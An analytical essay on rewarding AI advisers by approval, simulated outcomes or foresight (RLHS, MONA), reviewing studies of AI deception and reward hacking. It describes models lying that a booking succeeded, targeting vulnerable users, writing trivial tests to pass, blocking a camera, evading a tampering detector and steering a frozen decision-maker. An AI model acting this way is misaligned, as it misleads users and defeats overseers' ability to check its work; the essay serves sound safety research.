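Two experiments had already shown that training a model on approval can make its ratings a less reliable measure of the quality of its work. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. They then paid people to judge whether the answers and programs were correct, with bonuses for accuracy. The judges had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

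RLHF raised human approval of answers by 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points, depending on the reward model, and of programs by 14.3 points. Correctness barely improved, and people got worse at catching mistakes. With a reward model built for the question-answering task, they accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before RLHF and 65.1% afterwards. Their acceptance of wrong programs rose by 18.3 points. The trained model supported wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and wrote faulty programs that were harder to read and passed the tests that judges tended to try.

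These judges were assessing an existing answer, so they didn't have to predict how a purchase would turn out. But they had a similar problem to the television buyer, because much of their evidence came from the system they were judging. Wen and colleagues also show that the problem isn't limited to simulated raters, since they used 35 human evaluators for the passages and ten students for the programs, all working under time pressure.

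Wen and colleagues' programming result also applies to outcome rewards. They didn't have enough human verdicts to train a reward model for code, so they rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest tests in a set that averaged 34. Passing a test is a real result of running the program, and persuasive wording couldn't affect it. Training still produced code that passed the easy tests and failed others. Rewarding an adviser has the same weakness when raters see only part of an outcome.

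In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, the assistant had to book a ticket with a tool that returned an error. The user couldn't see the error and tended to give a bad rating if the assistant mentioned it. Within a few rounds of training, the assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded. It also learned to talk users out of travelling after the tool had failed, for example by asking if they were sure about going to New York in such weather.

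Hindsight feedback should expose the first of these, because the traveller would find out that there was no ticket. The second is harder to detect, because someone who decided to stay at home would see nothing wrong with having no ticket and could still be pleased with the advice.

In another task, simulated users asked whether they should try something harmful, such as smoking, and rated the assistant's later messages after deciding. Those who went ahead had a good experience at first, which could raise their later ratings. The assistant learned to leave out the harms, and many more users made the harmful choice. Williams and colleagues call this setup unrealistic as a picture of users in general, but it is a clear example of how ratings given after users act on advice can still reward manipulation if they come before the damage.

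The researchers argue that training could find the few users on whom manipulative tactics work. In a therapy task, they designed some users to be gullible and dependent on the chatbot, and the rest to be more independent. Even when only 2% were vulnerable, the assistant learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encourage their harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. An average rating or a spot check could easily miss this. Filtering the training data with another language model helped in some cases, but sometimes led the assistant to use subtler manipulation.

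### What people think later

Experiments with real users confirm that people often like advice that flatters them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 participants in total. One used invented personal disputes, and the other had people discuss a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. Participants who got sycophantic advice were more convinced that they were in the right than those who got more critical advice. They were also less willing to apologise or make amends, by 28% in the invented disputes and 10% in the live conversations.

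In both experiments, participants rated the sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. A developer that trained on these ratings would reward the advice that made people less likely to repair their relationships. However, Cheng and colleagues asked about intentions straight after the advice and did not check whether anyone later apologised or regretted taking the chatbot's side.

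People don't necessarily become more critical of a sycophantic chatbot as they use it for longer. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Users of a sycophantic chatbot felt increasingly understood by it, and consistently rated their conversations as more helpful than users of a neutral one did. They also ended up slightly less satisfied with their real social lives, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale.

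The difference is small, but it illustrates a problem for later ratings. Someone who finds evenings with friends a little less satisfying than before has no obvious reason to blame a chatbot. The effect appears when groups are compared, which no individual user can do. A simulation could in principle include the effect, but only if its designers knew to look for it.

The best evidence on how ratings change once people have acted comes from *Who's in Charge?*, the analysis of conversations with Claude. Besides its main sample, the study examined over 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. It looked for conversations that might distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's value judgements or take over important personal decisions. All three kinds got more thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation.

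The researchers then looked for signs that the distortion had happened. Ratings fell well below average when users had adopted a value judgement that wasn't their own or acted against their values. Some had sent a partner or relative messages that the chatbot had written, and said afterwards that they regretted it instantly or that the words weren't really theirs. The RLHS argument predicts this reversal, which occurred here among real people facing real consequences.

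Users who had adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings. Most of those who had acted on such beliefs still held them, even when they had lost money or damaged relationships. In the main sample, the researchers found signs of adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of actions against the user's values in 0.018%. They therefore detected adopted false beliefs, which later ratings fail to penalise, more often than actions against the user's values, which later ratings penalise heavily.

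The reversal is also weaker evidence than it appears. Expressing regret was one of the main signs that someone had acted against their values, and people who express regret are likely to give bad ratings. A user who sent the chatbot's message and was happy with it would not show this sign. The ratings cover whole conversations, different users supplied the ratings before and after acting, and nobody knows how those users would have rated other advice. Anthropic adds that people who give feedback may be unlike other users and tend to rate conversations that stand out as very good or bad.

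The study also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, since thumbs data isn't the only influence on training. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, sampled up to 32 replies to each and used the reward model to select the best. Selecting from more replies did not substantially change the share of chosen replies that were disempowering. The reward model was therefore better than raw user ratings would suggest, but it gave little protection.

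### Flattering advice and people's choices

Sycophantic advice can still improve decisions. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 participants ten decisions each from a set of 30, including investing money, forecasting the stock market and sharing money with another person. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some chatted with an AI model before making their final choice, and others decided without it.

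The model was sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for the participant's initial leaning than against it. Yet the choices of people who leaned in opposite directions moved closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations on average, although 82.3% of the 249 researchers surveyed had predicted they would move further apart. The chat also made people more accurate on questions with a correct answer, by 0.12 standard deviations.

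Conlon and Schwardmann think that people took useful information from the advice and discounted the flattery. When the researchers made the model even more sycophantic, people's choices converged less, but still didn't move further apart than they had without AI. Choices converged more among people who used AI at least once a week, perhaps because they had learned what to expect.

This weakens one step in the case against immediate approval, since a buyer who discounts what the adviser says will have a less inflated forecast. But buyers can allow for one-sided arguments more easily than for an invented specification. If a chatbot always says that the television has 8K, a sceptical buyer can ignore the claim but still won't know which television to buy. The experiment also didn't train the models on participants' ratings, so it can't show the effects of continued training on them.

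Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic model less useful and less enjoyable, while Cheng and colleagues' participants preferred the sycophantic one. This may be because the experiments made different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared a sycophantic model with a deliberately less sycophantic one, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary model, which already flattered people, with a version that flattered them more.

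In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave one model four sets of instructions, ranging from accuracy-first to sycophantic. When a simulated user repeatedly challenged its answers, the version told to put accuracy first got 81.9% right, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version and 8.7% for the most sycophantic. People found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than all the others, but they didn't rate the sycophantic versions significantly higher than the ordinary one. These results suggest that rewarding immediate approval discourages a model from becoming more candid than current chatbots, but gives it less incentive to become more flattering.

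Naveed and Fain also had 198 people write emails and revise them with the model's feedback. The quality of the final emails didn't differ significantly among the four versions. Rewards based on the finished email would therefore not have clearly favored the accurate assistant in training, and rewards based on satisfaction ratings like these would have disfavored it.

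## The argument that outcome rewards train systems to steer the world

Critics of outcome rewards can accept the results from the simulated shops because they worry about more capable systems, which have more ways to influence what gets scored. Their argument predates the experiments by several years.

In Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, Stuhlmüller and Byun (2022) illustrate the argument with an AI that advises on business decisions. A developer could train it on trades, product launches and hiring decisions, and reward those that look good in hindsight. Or the developer could reward recommendations that look good in foresight to a supervisor with AI tools for evaluating them thoroughly. Stuhlmüller and Byun prefer foresight because an outcome measure can't fully distinguish what is good from what only seems good. If compromising a sensor or corrupting an institution is the easiest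 way to score well, they expect a capable enough system to do it eventually. They therefore see rewards based on hindsight as a cause of manipulation, although Liang and colleagues propose such rewards to prevent it.

The argument has four premises:

1. Training strengthens whatever behaviour raises the reward.
2. If the reward depends on later events, behaviour that controls those events raises it.
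3. Strong optimization finds ways to control those events that the designers didn't foresee, and some of these work through people.
4. What the system learns in training carries over to new situations.

If all four premises are true, an adviser trained on results will tend to steer people and events towards whatever its developer scored, including in situations nobody tested. The fourth premise needs its own evidence, because knowing which behaviour scores highest doesn't show what a system will pursue after training.

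### What becomes worth controlling

A control incentive is easiest to see in a causal diagram, where an arrow runs from one variable to another if the first directly affects the second. A system can have a control incentive over a variable only if a path of arrows leads from the system's output, through that variable, to its reward. Such a path makes the incentive possible, and the incentive exists if changing the variable would raise the reward.

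Suppose a technician's assessment determines the television adviser's reward. The adviser's message can affect the buyer's beliefs, and through them the buyer's choice, the result of the purchase and finally the technician's score. The televisions' specifications also affect the result, but the message can't change them, so the adviser has to take the resolution of Option A as given. Because the adviser can influence its score through the buyer's choice, it has an incentive to control that choice.

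When an adviser is rewarded for immediate approval, its message affects the buyer's beliefs, and those beliefs affect the rating. The purchase happens later and doesn't affect the reward, so the adviser has an incentive to control what the buyer thinks but not what the buyer does.

| Could the adviser gain by controlling this? | Immediate approval | Simulated outcome | Measured real outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
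| The buyer's beliefs | Yes, to raise the rating | Yes, to guide the choice | Yes, to guide the choice |
| The buyer's choice | No | Yes | Yes |
| The product's features | No | No | No |
| The record of the real result | No | No | Yes, if messages can affect it |

The diagram has the same arrow for honest and dishonest influence on the buyer's choice. Suppose the adviser truthfully says that nothing in the shop has 8K, but 30 buyers in 100 like the look of Option A and buy it anyway. Each of them scores −1, so the honest answer averages −0.3. If the adviser falsely adds that Option A sometimes catches fire, only 5 in 100 buy it, and the average rises to −0.05. Training on the technician's score would favour the lie. Training on immediate approval might not, because people who like Option A probably don't want to hear that it's dangerous. The numbers are invented, but the problem doesn't depend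 on measurement error, since the technician assesses every television correctly.

The second premise therefore holds for advice if training credits the message with the later event. If each message gets credit only for what happens within a day, a result next month creates no incentive. RLHS credits messages with later events because each comparison covers a whole conversation and its simulated result.

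The first premise also depends on how the learning algorithm assigns credit. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) trained two versions of one algorithm on the same feedback, one with a statistical correction and one without. The two versions settled on different behaviour, so what a system learns depends on how the algorithm uses the feedback as well as on what the feedback rewards.

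### Methods the designers did not expect

Uesato and colleagues tested the third premise in a simulated three-dimensional world where an agent collected apples. Small apples were worth 1 point, and a large one behind a locked door was worth 10. The distance between two blocks in the same world encoded the reward the agent received, so the agent could raise its reward by moving a block.

An ordinary reinforcement learning agent tampered with the blocks in 78% of episodes and averaged 1.0 real points. An agent whose reward didn't pass through the blocks averaged 14.8. It had nothing to gain from disturbing them but still did so in 6% of episodes, which is a rough baseline for accidents.

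The researchers then trained a neural network to detect tampering. It caught every episode with tampering when they tested it on an ordinary agent it hadn't been trained on. Next, they trained an agent with a penalty for behaviour the detector flagged. This agent eventually learned to turn back and forth between the blocks, moving each a little at a time. It tampered in 84% of episodes, and in 46% it did so without the detector ending the episode.

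This is good evidence that optimization can get around a safeguard that looked perfect beforehand. It is weaker evidence about advice, because the researchers deliberately put the blocks within reach and the world contained no people. The closest evidence so far for control through people is the assistant that Williams and colleagues trained, which talked users out of travelling after its booking tool had failed. However, they rewarded it with users' ratings rather than measured outcomes.

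*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a formal version of the argument. It calls an objective consequentialist if the reward depends only on the outcome, and deontological if it evaluates the actions themselves. In one example, an AI agent maintains the software for an energy grid and gets a higher reward for fewer outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds. It then modifies the simulator so that the tests still pass.

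A designer could forbid each of these tricks after noticing it, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many to list in advance. Their main theorem gives a minimum for how much information about the designer's preferences a safe reward must contain:

I ≥ (1/p) · D(v ‖ q)

Here I is the information in bits, and v is the lowest average value that counts as safe. The value q is roughly what the designer gets if a very capable agent pursues a reward unrelated to anything the designer wants. The probability p is the best chance such an agent has of bringing about any one particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. D measures how far apart v and q are:

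D(v ‖ q) = v log₂(v/q) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − q))

The factor 1/p appears because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be possible. If only one in a million is, the reward has to identify about a million safe outcomes before one is likely to be available. With v at 0.5 and q at 0.001, D is about 4 bits, so the reward needs at least four million bits. A rater's choice between two answers supplies at most one bit, so the 10,000 comparisons used in each RLHS setting would fall well short. Marklund and colleagues think the real numbers could be far larger, because specifying one outcome could take terabytes and there could be millions or billions of outcomes to specify.

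The theorem assumes an agent that knows its environment and maximizes its reward perfectly, and a designer who fixes the reward in advance. It also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other, which is unrealistic, since a buyer who hates one 4K TV will probably hate the next one too. A second theorem allows groups of outcomes to share a value, but Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement can stay enormous if each group as a whole is as hard to reach as a single outcome.

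In the television shop, the adviser can bring about only four results, and the technician scores all of them correctly. Each result is easy to reach, so p is close to 1 and the minimum is a few bits. The theorem therefore has little relevance to the shop. It applies more to an adviser that talks to millions of people for years and can affect far more than a purchase.

Marklund and colleagues also prove that a reward with very little information can still be useful if the designer limits how hard the agent optimizes it. The limit is a penalty for moving away from a starting policy, much like the one in ordinary RLHF. They prove that a suitable penalty strength exists but don't show how to find it. The result is consistent with the experiments by Liang and colleagues, in which small models with limited training got useful results from a simple reward.

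In a comment on the Ought post, Vendrov questions whether outcome-trained systems are harder to manage. Vendrov argues that knowing the outcome and environment a system was trained on probably makes its behaviour and failures easier to predict than those of an equally capable program with thousands of lines of human-written code. Developers may also find it easier to search automatically for inputs that make the trained system fail. If so, they might do better to use scarce human supervision to specify the outcome.

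The apple experiment partly supports Vendrov. Anyone who knew that the agent's reward came from the blocks could have predicted that it would move them, as the researchers did. But the detector also had to recognise how the agent would move them, and the researchers failed to predict that.

### Rewarding the steps instead

Stuhlmüller and Byun's alternative is process supervision, which rewards each sound step of the work, regardless of the outcome. In their example, an assistant helps a user decide whether to take iron supplements. It would clarify the question, search for studies, and check whether each was a randomized trial in people similar to the user. It would then discard the unsuitable studies and summarize the rest. A supervisor could check each step without waiting to see whether the user felt better, and the assistant would gain nothing from persuading the user that they did.

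They also point out that outcomes are hard to collect for the questions where good advice would matter most, such as the effects of a policy over decades. Data is much easier to collect for short tasks, such as persuading people in brief conversations. Training on the available outcomes could therefore make a system persuasive long before it had much foresight. Simulated outcomes avoid the delay but depend on the simulator's forecasts.

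Stuhlmüller and Byun give most of the credit for their ideas to Paul Christiano and Jonathan Uesato. In 2014 Christiano proposed approval-directed agents, which choose the action they expect an overseer to rate most highly after careful thought. The overseer can consider the distant future, but the agent considers nothing beyond the rating. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues later tested this combination of short-sighted optimization and far-sighted approval in *MONA* (2025).

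Uesato and colleagues give the example of a personal assistant that regularly asks whether its user is satisfied. If training rewards total satisfaction over time, the assistant could learn to make the user easier to please. Suppose good ordinary service earns a rating of 4 every week for five weeks, a total of 20. If the assistant instead spends the first week talking the user into lower standards, it earns a 3 that week and a 5 in each of the next four, for a higher total of 23.

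If training credits each action only with its own rating, it favors ordinary service in the first week, by 4 to 3. Later ratings would still rise if the user's standards fell, but they wouldn't reinforce the message that had lowered those standards.

In the apple world, short-sighted training on approval cut tampering to 18% of episodes with one algorithm and 26% with another. These agents moved the blocks when they came across them but didn't seek them out. The approval came from a network that researchers had trained on the true rewards, so its approval was more accurate than most human supervisors' would be.

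### Separating the action from the rating

An approval-trained agent can still gain if an action immediately distorts its own rating. Uesato and colleagues address this with decoupled approval. At each step, the system draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one of them and asks the supervisor to rate the other, which they call the query. Training then uses the rating to make the query more or less likely:

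Observed rating = δ(s, k) + c(s′)

In this formula, s is the current situation, k is the query and δ is the supervisor's genuine approval of it. The distortion c depends on s′, the situation after the action the system actually took. The system chose that action independently of the query, so on average the distortion raises the ratings of good and bad queries equally and doesn't affect which ones training favours.

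Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an adviser sends an honest message half the time and a flattering one the other half. The supervisor's genuine approval is 5 for honesty and 3 for flattery, but anyone who has just been flattered adds 4 points to their next rating.

| How the adviser gets its ratings | Honest message | Flattering message | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor rates the message just sent | 5 | 7 | Flattery |
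| Supervisor rates an independent query | 7 | 5 | Honesty |
| Independent query, but flattery adds 6 points only to ratings of flattery | 5 | 6 | Flattery |

In the apple world, decoupling cut tampering from 18% to 6% with one algorithm, which matched the baseline for accidental tampering. With the other algorithm, tampering fell from 26% to 12%. Agents trained with decoupling also collected slightly more real points than those trained on ordinary approval.

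The proof requires the distortion to be the same for every query, and the last row of the table shows why. Flattery that puts the supervisor in a good mood may raise all ratings equally. But if flattery convinces the supervisor that advisers ought to flatter people, it raises some ratings more than others, and decoupling doesn't remove the incentive to flatter in this way.

A further difficulty is that a supervisor has to read advice to rate it, and may be misled just by reading it, even if the buyer never sees it. In the apple world, by contrast, a supervisor can rate a movement without the agent making it.

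### Approval can be steered too

A rater's judgment is part of the world too, and the RLHS experiments showed how well an adviser can learn to control it. Rewarding approval instead of outcomes gives the system reason to control less of the world, but it still has reason to control the rater.

Byrnes (2023) accepts much of this objection in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*. Byrnes considers a system that thinks in isolation and then proposes a step, which a human auditor sometimes grades before anyone carries it out. Training never uses the step's real-world results. Byrnes agrees that this avoids rewarding the system for gaining power unnoticed. But the training still rewards proposals for looking better than they are, and Byrnes expects the system's explanations to turn gradually into subtle manipulation, and into disinformation where auditors can't check the facts.

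Byrnes considers this much less bad than a system that manipulates people into helping it escape human control. He may be right, but misleading advice is exactly the harm that someone asking about a pension wants to avoid. Much of the steering argument is about catastrophes, whereas Liang and colleagues are trying to prevent bad purchases, and a training method could reduce one of these dangers while increasing the other.

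Process supervision also differs from a thumbs-up button in who does the rating. A supervisor with the specifications would reject both the false claim about 8K, which the buyer's immediate rating rewards, and the invented fire, which the technician's score rewards. The supervisor needs the facts and time to check them, so just collecting the rating before the purchase wouldn't be enough.

Another objection is that a supervisor who approves far-sighted plans has to predict their consequences, and so can build the same mistakes into the approval. There is a mathematical reason to take this seriously. Let M(s, a) be the approval for action a in situation s, and define a reward

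R = M(s, a) − γ · max M(s′, a′)

where the maximum is the best approval available in the next situation, s′, and γ is the discount factor. A far-sighted system trained on R then has the same best behaviour as a short-sighted system trained on M. If a message earns an approval of 4, the best next message earns 5 and γ is 0.9, then R is 4 − 4.5 = −0.5. Adding the discounted value of what comes next gives −0.5 + 0.9 × 5, which is 4 again.

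Short-sighted training doesn't exclude any kind of behaviour by itself, and a supervisor who approves of gaining influence over buyers will reward it. But the supervisor can look at the method and refuse to approve it, while a purely consequentialist reward doesn't depend on the method. The equivalence also fails to hold when the system can interfere with its ratings, because only a far-sighted system then has a reason to create opportunities to tamper with them later.

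Byrnes is more doubtful that such systems could do much that is useful. Suppose an AI designing an aircraft proposes to email a bolt supplier about the temperature at which it tempers its steel. To reward good proposals, the auditor must tell this email from perhaps a million similar ones that wouldn't help, which could mean redoing much of the project. Or the AI might propose spending $225 on a laser safety standard because it is unsure about a rule, and the auditor can't see whether it is really unsure or already knows the answer.

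Byrnes suspects that rewarding approval instead of outcomes could reduce a system's capability so much that it achieves nothing important. This assumes that advanced AI will learn somewhat as a human brain does, and Byrnes warns that the judgement may not apply to language models. The loss of capability should be small when a supervisor can look up the answer, as with a television's resolution. It matters more when an adviser has found an unusual pension strategy that is right for reasons the supervisor can't follow. An approval reward would discourage the strategy, while an outcome reward would favour it if a simulation or real results showed that it worked. Marklund and colleagues make the same case for consequentialist objectives, which could reward a system for curing cancer without the designer knowing how.

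### From the reward to what the system pursues

The fourth premise is especially important for RLHS because it trains advisers only with simulated customers. An adviser could steer a real buyer only if what it learned in simulation carried over.

Hindsight feedback in the marketplace also made the adviser's answers more truthful on unrelated tests, contrary to what the critics fear. But the adviser may have learned either to tell the truth or to say whatever leads to a good purchase. None of the tests included a case where a lie would work better than the truth, which is the only kind of case that could distinguish the two.

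A system's learned goals can also cover a different time span from its reward. Byrnes argues that short-sighted training could still produce a system that cares about the distant future. To predict what an auditor will approve, the system has to form expectations about what its proposals would lead to. Those expectations partly match the auditor's, so wanting certain long-term results may help the system do well in audits. Training would then strengthen the long-term goal.

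Byrnes concedes that training will correct a system that gives up approval now for a later gain. But it will not correct a goal that never conflicts with approval during training. A capable system with such a goal might first act against the auditor's wishes in an unfamiliar situation, when correction would come too late. Byrnes offers this as a prediction about future systems and has no experiment to support it.

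The same gap exists for outcome rewards. An adviser can earn a high outcome reward by reporting the features it knows and admitting when one is unspecified, without having any goal about what buyers do. Marklund and colleagues leave open whether training produces such a goal. They note that developers often stop training early and release the system with its parameters frozen, so it isn't explicitly optimizing anything when people use it. Some researchers worry that it may still behave as if it were, and Marklund and colleagues call for work on when frozen systems are safe.

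A developer who keeps training the adviser on real buyers' results after release has less reason to wait for that answer. Their choices would then affect the reward directly, and each update could strengthen whatever adviser behavior had influenced those choices.

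## An experiment in which approval was tied to outcomes

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the critics' alternative to outcome rewards by training systems on an overseer's forecast of whether each step would help. Their method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), prevented reward hacking that ordinary reinforcement learning produced in three tasks. But the hacking returned in one of these tasks when they replaced the forecast with the score from letting the next step play out, which is similar to how RLHS evaluates advice.

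### Hacking in one step or several

Reward hacking means getting a high reward through behaviour the designers would reject if they understood it. In single-step reward hacking, one action earns the reward by itself. The false claim about 8K is an example under immediate approval, because that sentence alone raises the rating. Multi-step reward hacking takes at least two actions, none of which would earn the reward alone.

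Suppose the television adviser first writes a checklist of the buyer's needs and then recommends a set, and its reward depends on how much of the checklist the set satisfies. Leaving 8K off the checklist earns nothing in itself, and recommending a 4K set scores badly if 8K is on the list. But an adviser that leaves 8K off and then recommends a 4K set gets a perfect score, even though the buyer needs 8K.

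Farquhar and colleagues consider multi-step hacks more dangerous because early steps can undermine the evaluation of later ones, or lead to situations no person has seen before. Their example is AlphaGo, a program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 with the help of a move that experts first took for a blunder. The reward in Go is perfectly specified, so a baffling move that wins is a good move. If the reward is flawed, a baffling plan that scores well could be brilliant or a hack, and the overseer may be unable to tell which.

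Developers usually deal with reward hacking by noticing it and changing the reward. MONA is meant for cases where they don't notice.

### From the ordinary objective to MONA

At step *i* the system is in situation sᵢ and chooses an action aᵢ. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains it to choose the action that gives the highest average value of

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + γ r(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ² r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + …

and so on to the last step. Here r is the reward for a step, and γ is the discount factor. Because of the later terms, training credits the checklist with the score that the recommendation earns afterwards.

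MONA drops those terms, leaving

r(sᵢ, aᵢ)

This makes the optimization myopic, or short-sighted. On its own it would often produce a useless system, since a checklist that earns nothing when written gives the adviser no reason to write a good one. MONA therefore adds an approval term:

rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ)

rᴵ is the immediate reward, and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The system can still learn long plans, but only if the overseer expects each step to help.

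The table applies this to the checklist, with invented numbers and a discount factor of 1. The overseer hasn't noticed that 8K is missing, so both checklists get the same approval.

| | Checklist with 8K | Checklist without 8K |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of the checklist | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Score for the recommendation that follows | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Credit to the checklist in ordinary training | 1.4 | 1.9 |
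| Credit to the checklist under MONA | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Ordinary training strengthens the habit of leaving out 8K. Under MONA the two checklists score the same, so training doesn't push the adviser towards the incomplete one, even though nobody has noticed the omission. But it also wouldn't correct an adviser that already tended to leave out 8K, unless the overseer noticed.

The approval also must not depend on the observed consequences of the action. In a blog post about the method, Farquhar and colleagues allow the overseer to consider the system's own explanation, consult a prediction market or spend thousands of hours researching what would probably happen. The overseer may not check what did happen, or use scores for individual steps that someone has worked out from the results.

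According to Theorem 3.1 in the paper, an ordinary agent taking an action has a control incentive over the immediate result, every later state and every later reward, while a MONA agent has one only over the immediate result and the reward and approval for that action. The proof uses a causal diagram. An action affects the next state, which affects the one after it, and in ordinary training each of these states leads to a reward that counts. Under MONA the later rewards don't count, so no path runs from the action through a later state to anything the agent is trained to increase.

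The proof depends on the rule that approval must not use later results. If it did, an arrow would run from the result to the approval, and the agent would again have something to gain by controlling that result. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the agent still has an incentive to manipulate the overseer even when the overseer follows the rule.

### Easy tests and a blocked camera

In the test-writing task, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash received a programming problem in plain English. It wrote ten tests for a solution, then a program to pass them. Another copy of the model scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on how well they covered the problem. The program's reward was the share of those tests it passed, with a small penalty for length. The researchers measured real quality with separate tests that did not affect the reward.

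After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent had learned to write trivial tests. For a problem about sorting a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already sorted, and then wrote a program that returned the list unchanged. Later in training it settled on programs that returned a constant. It got high rewards but did badly on the separate tests. The MONA agent got lower rewards but did better on the separate tests, and for the sorting problem it called Python's sorting function.

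Both agents received the same feedback, and both tried the trick during training. The only difference was whether the program's reward counted towards the tests written beforehand. This is good evidence that MONA can work without the overseer detecting anything, because coverage was not part of the scoring. The setup was artificial in one respect, because Gemini was already good at these problems and the researchers left room for improvement by telling it that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions. They think this subtly affected what the model explored.

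Wen and colleagues had also found that models trained on easy tests write programs that pass those tests but fail others. People chose the tests in that study, whereas in this experiment the agent could make its own tests easier. An adviser that helps define what counts as a good purchase could likewise make that standard easier to meet.

The camera task is a small grid containing two boxes and a hole. The agent gets 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 for each move. The designers want only one box in the hole, so a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent can get around this by first blocking the camera's view with one box, then pushing both into the hole. An intended solution of 10 moves would earn 0.90 points, while this hack would earn 1.80 if it took 20 moves.

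Agents that optimized over many steps learned to block the camera, but MONA agents did not. MONA also trained the hack out of an agent that began by using it every time, so it did more than keep agents from discovering the hack.

Heath (2026) checked these results in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, using data the DeepMind team had released. The ordinary agent hacked in 91.5% of episodes and behaved as intended in 7.7%. The MONA agent hacked in 0.0% and behaved as intended in 99.9%. These percentages confirm the original results but aren't an independent replication, because they don't come from newly trained agents.

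The overseer in the camera task was also unusually good, because the researchers calculated its approval from a policy that already solved the task as intended. When they added random noise to the approval, agents needed to plan further ahead to succeed, but some planning horizons still gave strong performance without hacking. However, random noise is easier to cope with than a consistent bias, such as an overseer who always approves of cheerful advice.

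### A frozen decision-maker supplies the approval

In the third task, the agent summarized each loan application and then accepted or rejected the loan using only the summary. It was supposed to ignore the applicant's nationality. Ordinary training let nationality influence the decisions, and MONA did not. When the researchers tested this by changing only the nationality on applications, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply, while the MONA agent's barely changed.

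The researchers deliberately biased the data. The applicant's cash flow predicted the answer marked as correct in 70% of cases, and nationality predicted it in all of them. A correct decision earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, while one that used it could average 1. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and the ordinary agent scored more.

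Farquhar and colleagues then changed how they computed the approval for the summary. They had a frozen model, which training doesn't change, read the summary and decide on the loan, and they used the score for its decision as the approval. The agent was still trained myopically, and since it no longer made the decision that determined its reward, it couldn't plan a trick for its later self to complete. But it quickly learned to write summaries that led the frozen model to decide according to nationality.

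Myopic training didn't help because the later decision was now part of the approval. The agent could raise its reward by influencing a decision-maker that had not been trained to cooperate with it. Another of the paper's tests also suggests that this kind of influence is possible. Early in ordinary training, a frozen model reading the agent's summaries earned almost as much as the agent did with its own decisions. The agent only later learned a strategy that depended on making the decision itself.

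A customer, like the frozen model, reads what the AI wrote and then acts. Farquhar and colleagues describe sycophancy as a single-step hack that Liang and colleagues address with hindsight, and they call their own loan result "a concrete failure model of hindsight feedback". They think it would be safer to use foresight feedback for future systems with superhuman abilities and to deal with single-step hacks by other means, such as scalable oversight, which covers methods for helping people judge work they couldn't evaluate unaided.

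### Does the loan result refute hindsight simulation?

Both designs reward the AI's text according to what happens after someone acts on it. The loan experiment shows that a short-sighted agent can learn to steer a reader when its reward depends on the reader's decision. RLHS has no special protection against this, and Liang and colleagues intend the adviser to influence the customer's choice.

The two designs differ in what they count as a good result.

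| | Loan task with a frozen decision-maker | RLHS marketplace |
|---|---|---|
| What earns the reward | The summary | The advice |
| Who acts on it | A frozen model | A simulated customer |
| What decides the reward | Whether the decision matches a biased label | The preference of a customer who knows whether the purchase met the stated need |
| Can the unwanted behaviour raise the best possible score? | Yes, from 0.4 to 1 | No, if the need is clear and the adviser knows the facts |

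The loan agent could gain 0.6 by bringing nationality into the decision. If the labels had depended only on cash flow, a plain summary would have earned a perfect score, so bringing in nationality would have gained nothing. Repeating the frozen-model experiment with such labels would show how much of the failure came from letting the decision take effect and how much from the bias in the labels.

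In the marketplace, the outcome shows whether the purchase meets the customer's stated requirement, so hindsight feedback penalizes a false claim about 8K. The loan result gives no reason to doubt this part of the RLHS argument.

It does show that training on a wrong or incomplete outcome can favour text that scores well but leads to a bad decision. The loan labels were wrong because they included something they shouldn't have. RLHS failed in a similar way in the dishwasher case, where the outcome was incomplete because the customer couldn't see that a cheaper model also qualified.

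The refutation therefore holds only against versions of hindsight that rely on a flawed outcome measure. Farquhar and colleagues can reply that most realistic cases involve such a measure. They knew about the bias in their labels because they had put it there, but a developer who scores financial advice by customers' returns over a year may not know that the measure rewards hidden risk. With MONA, the developer doesn't have to find such flaws, because approval never depends on the outcome.

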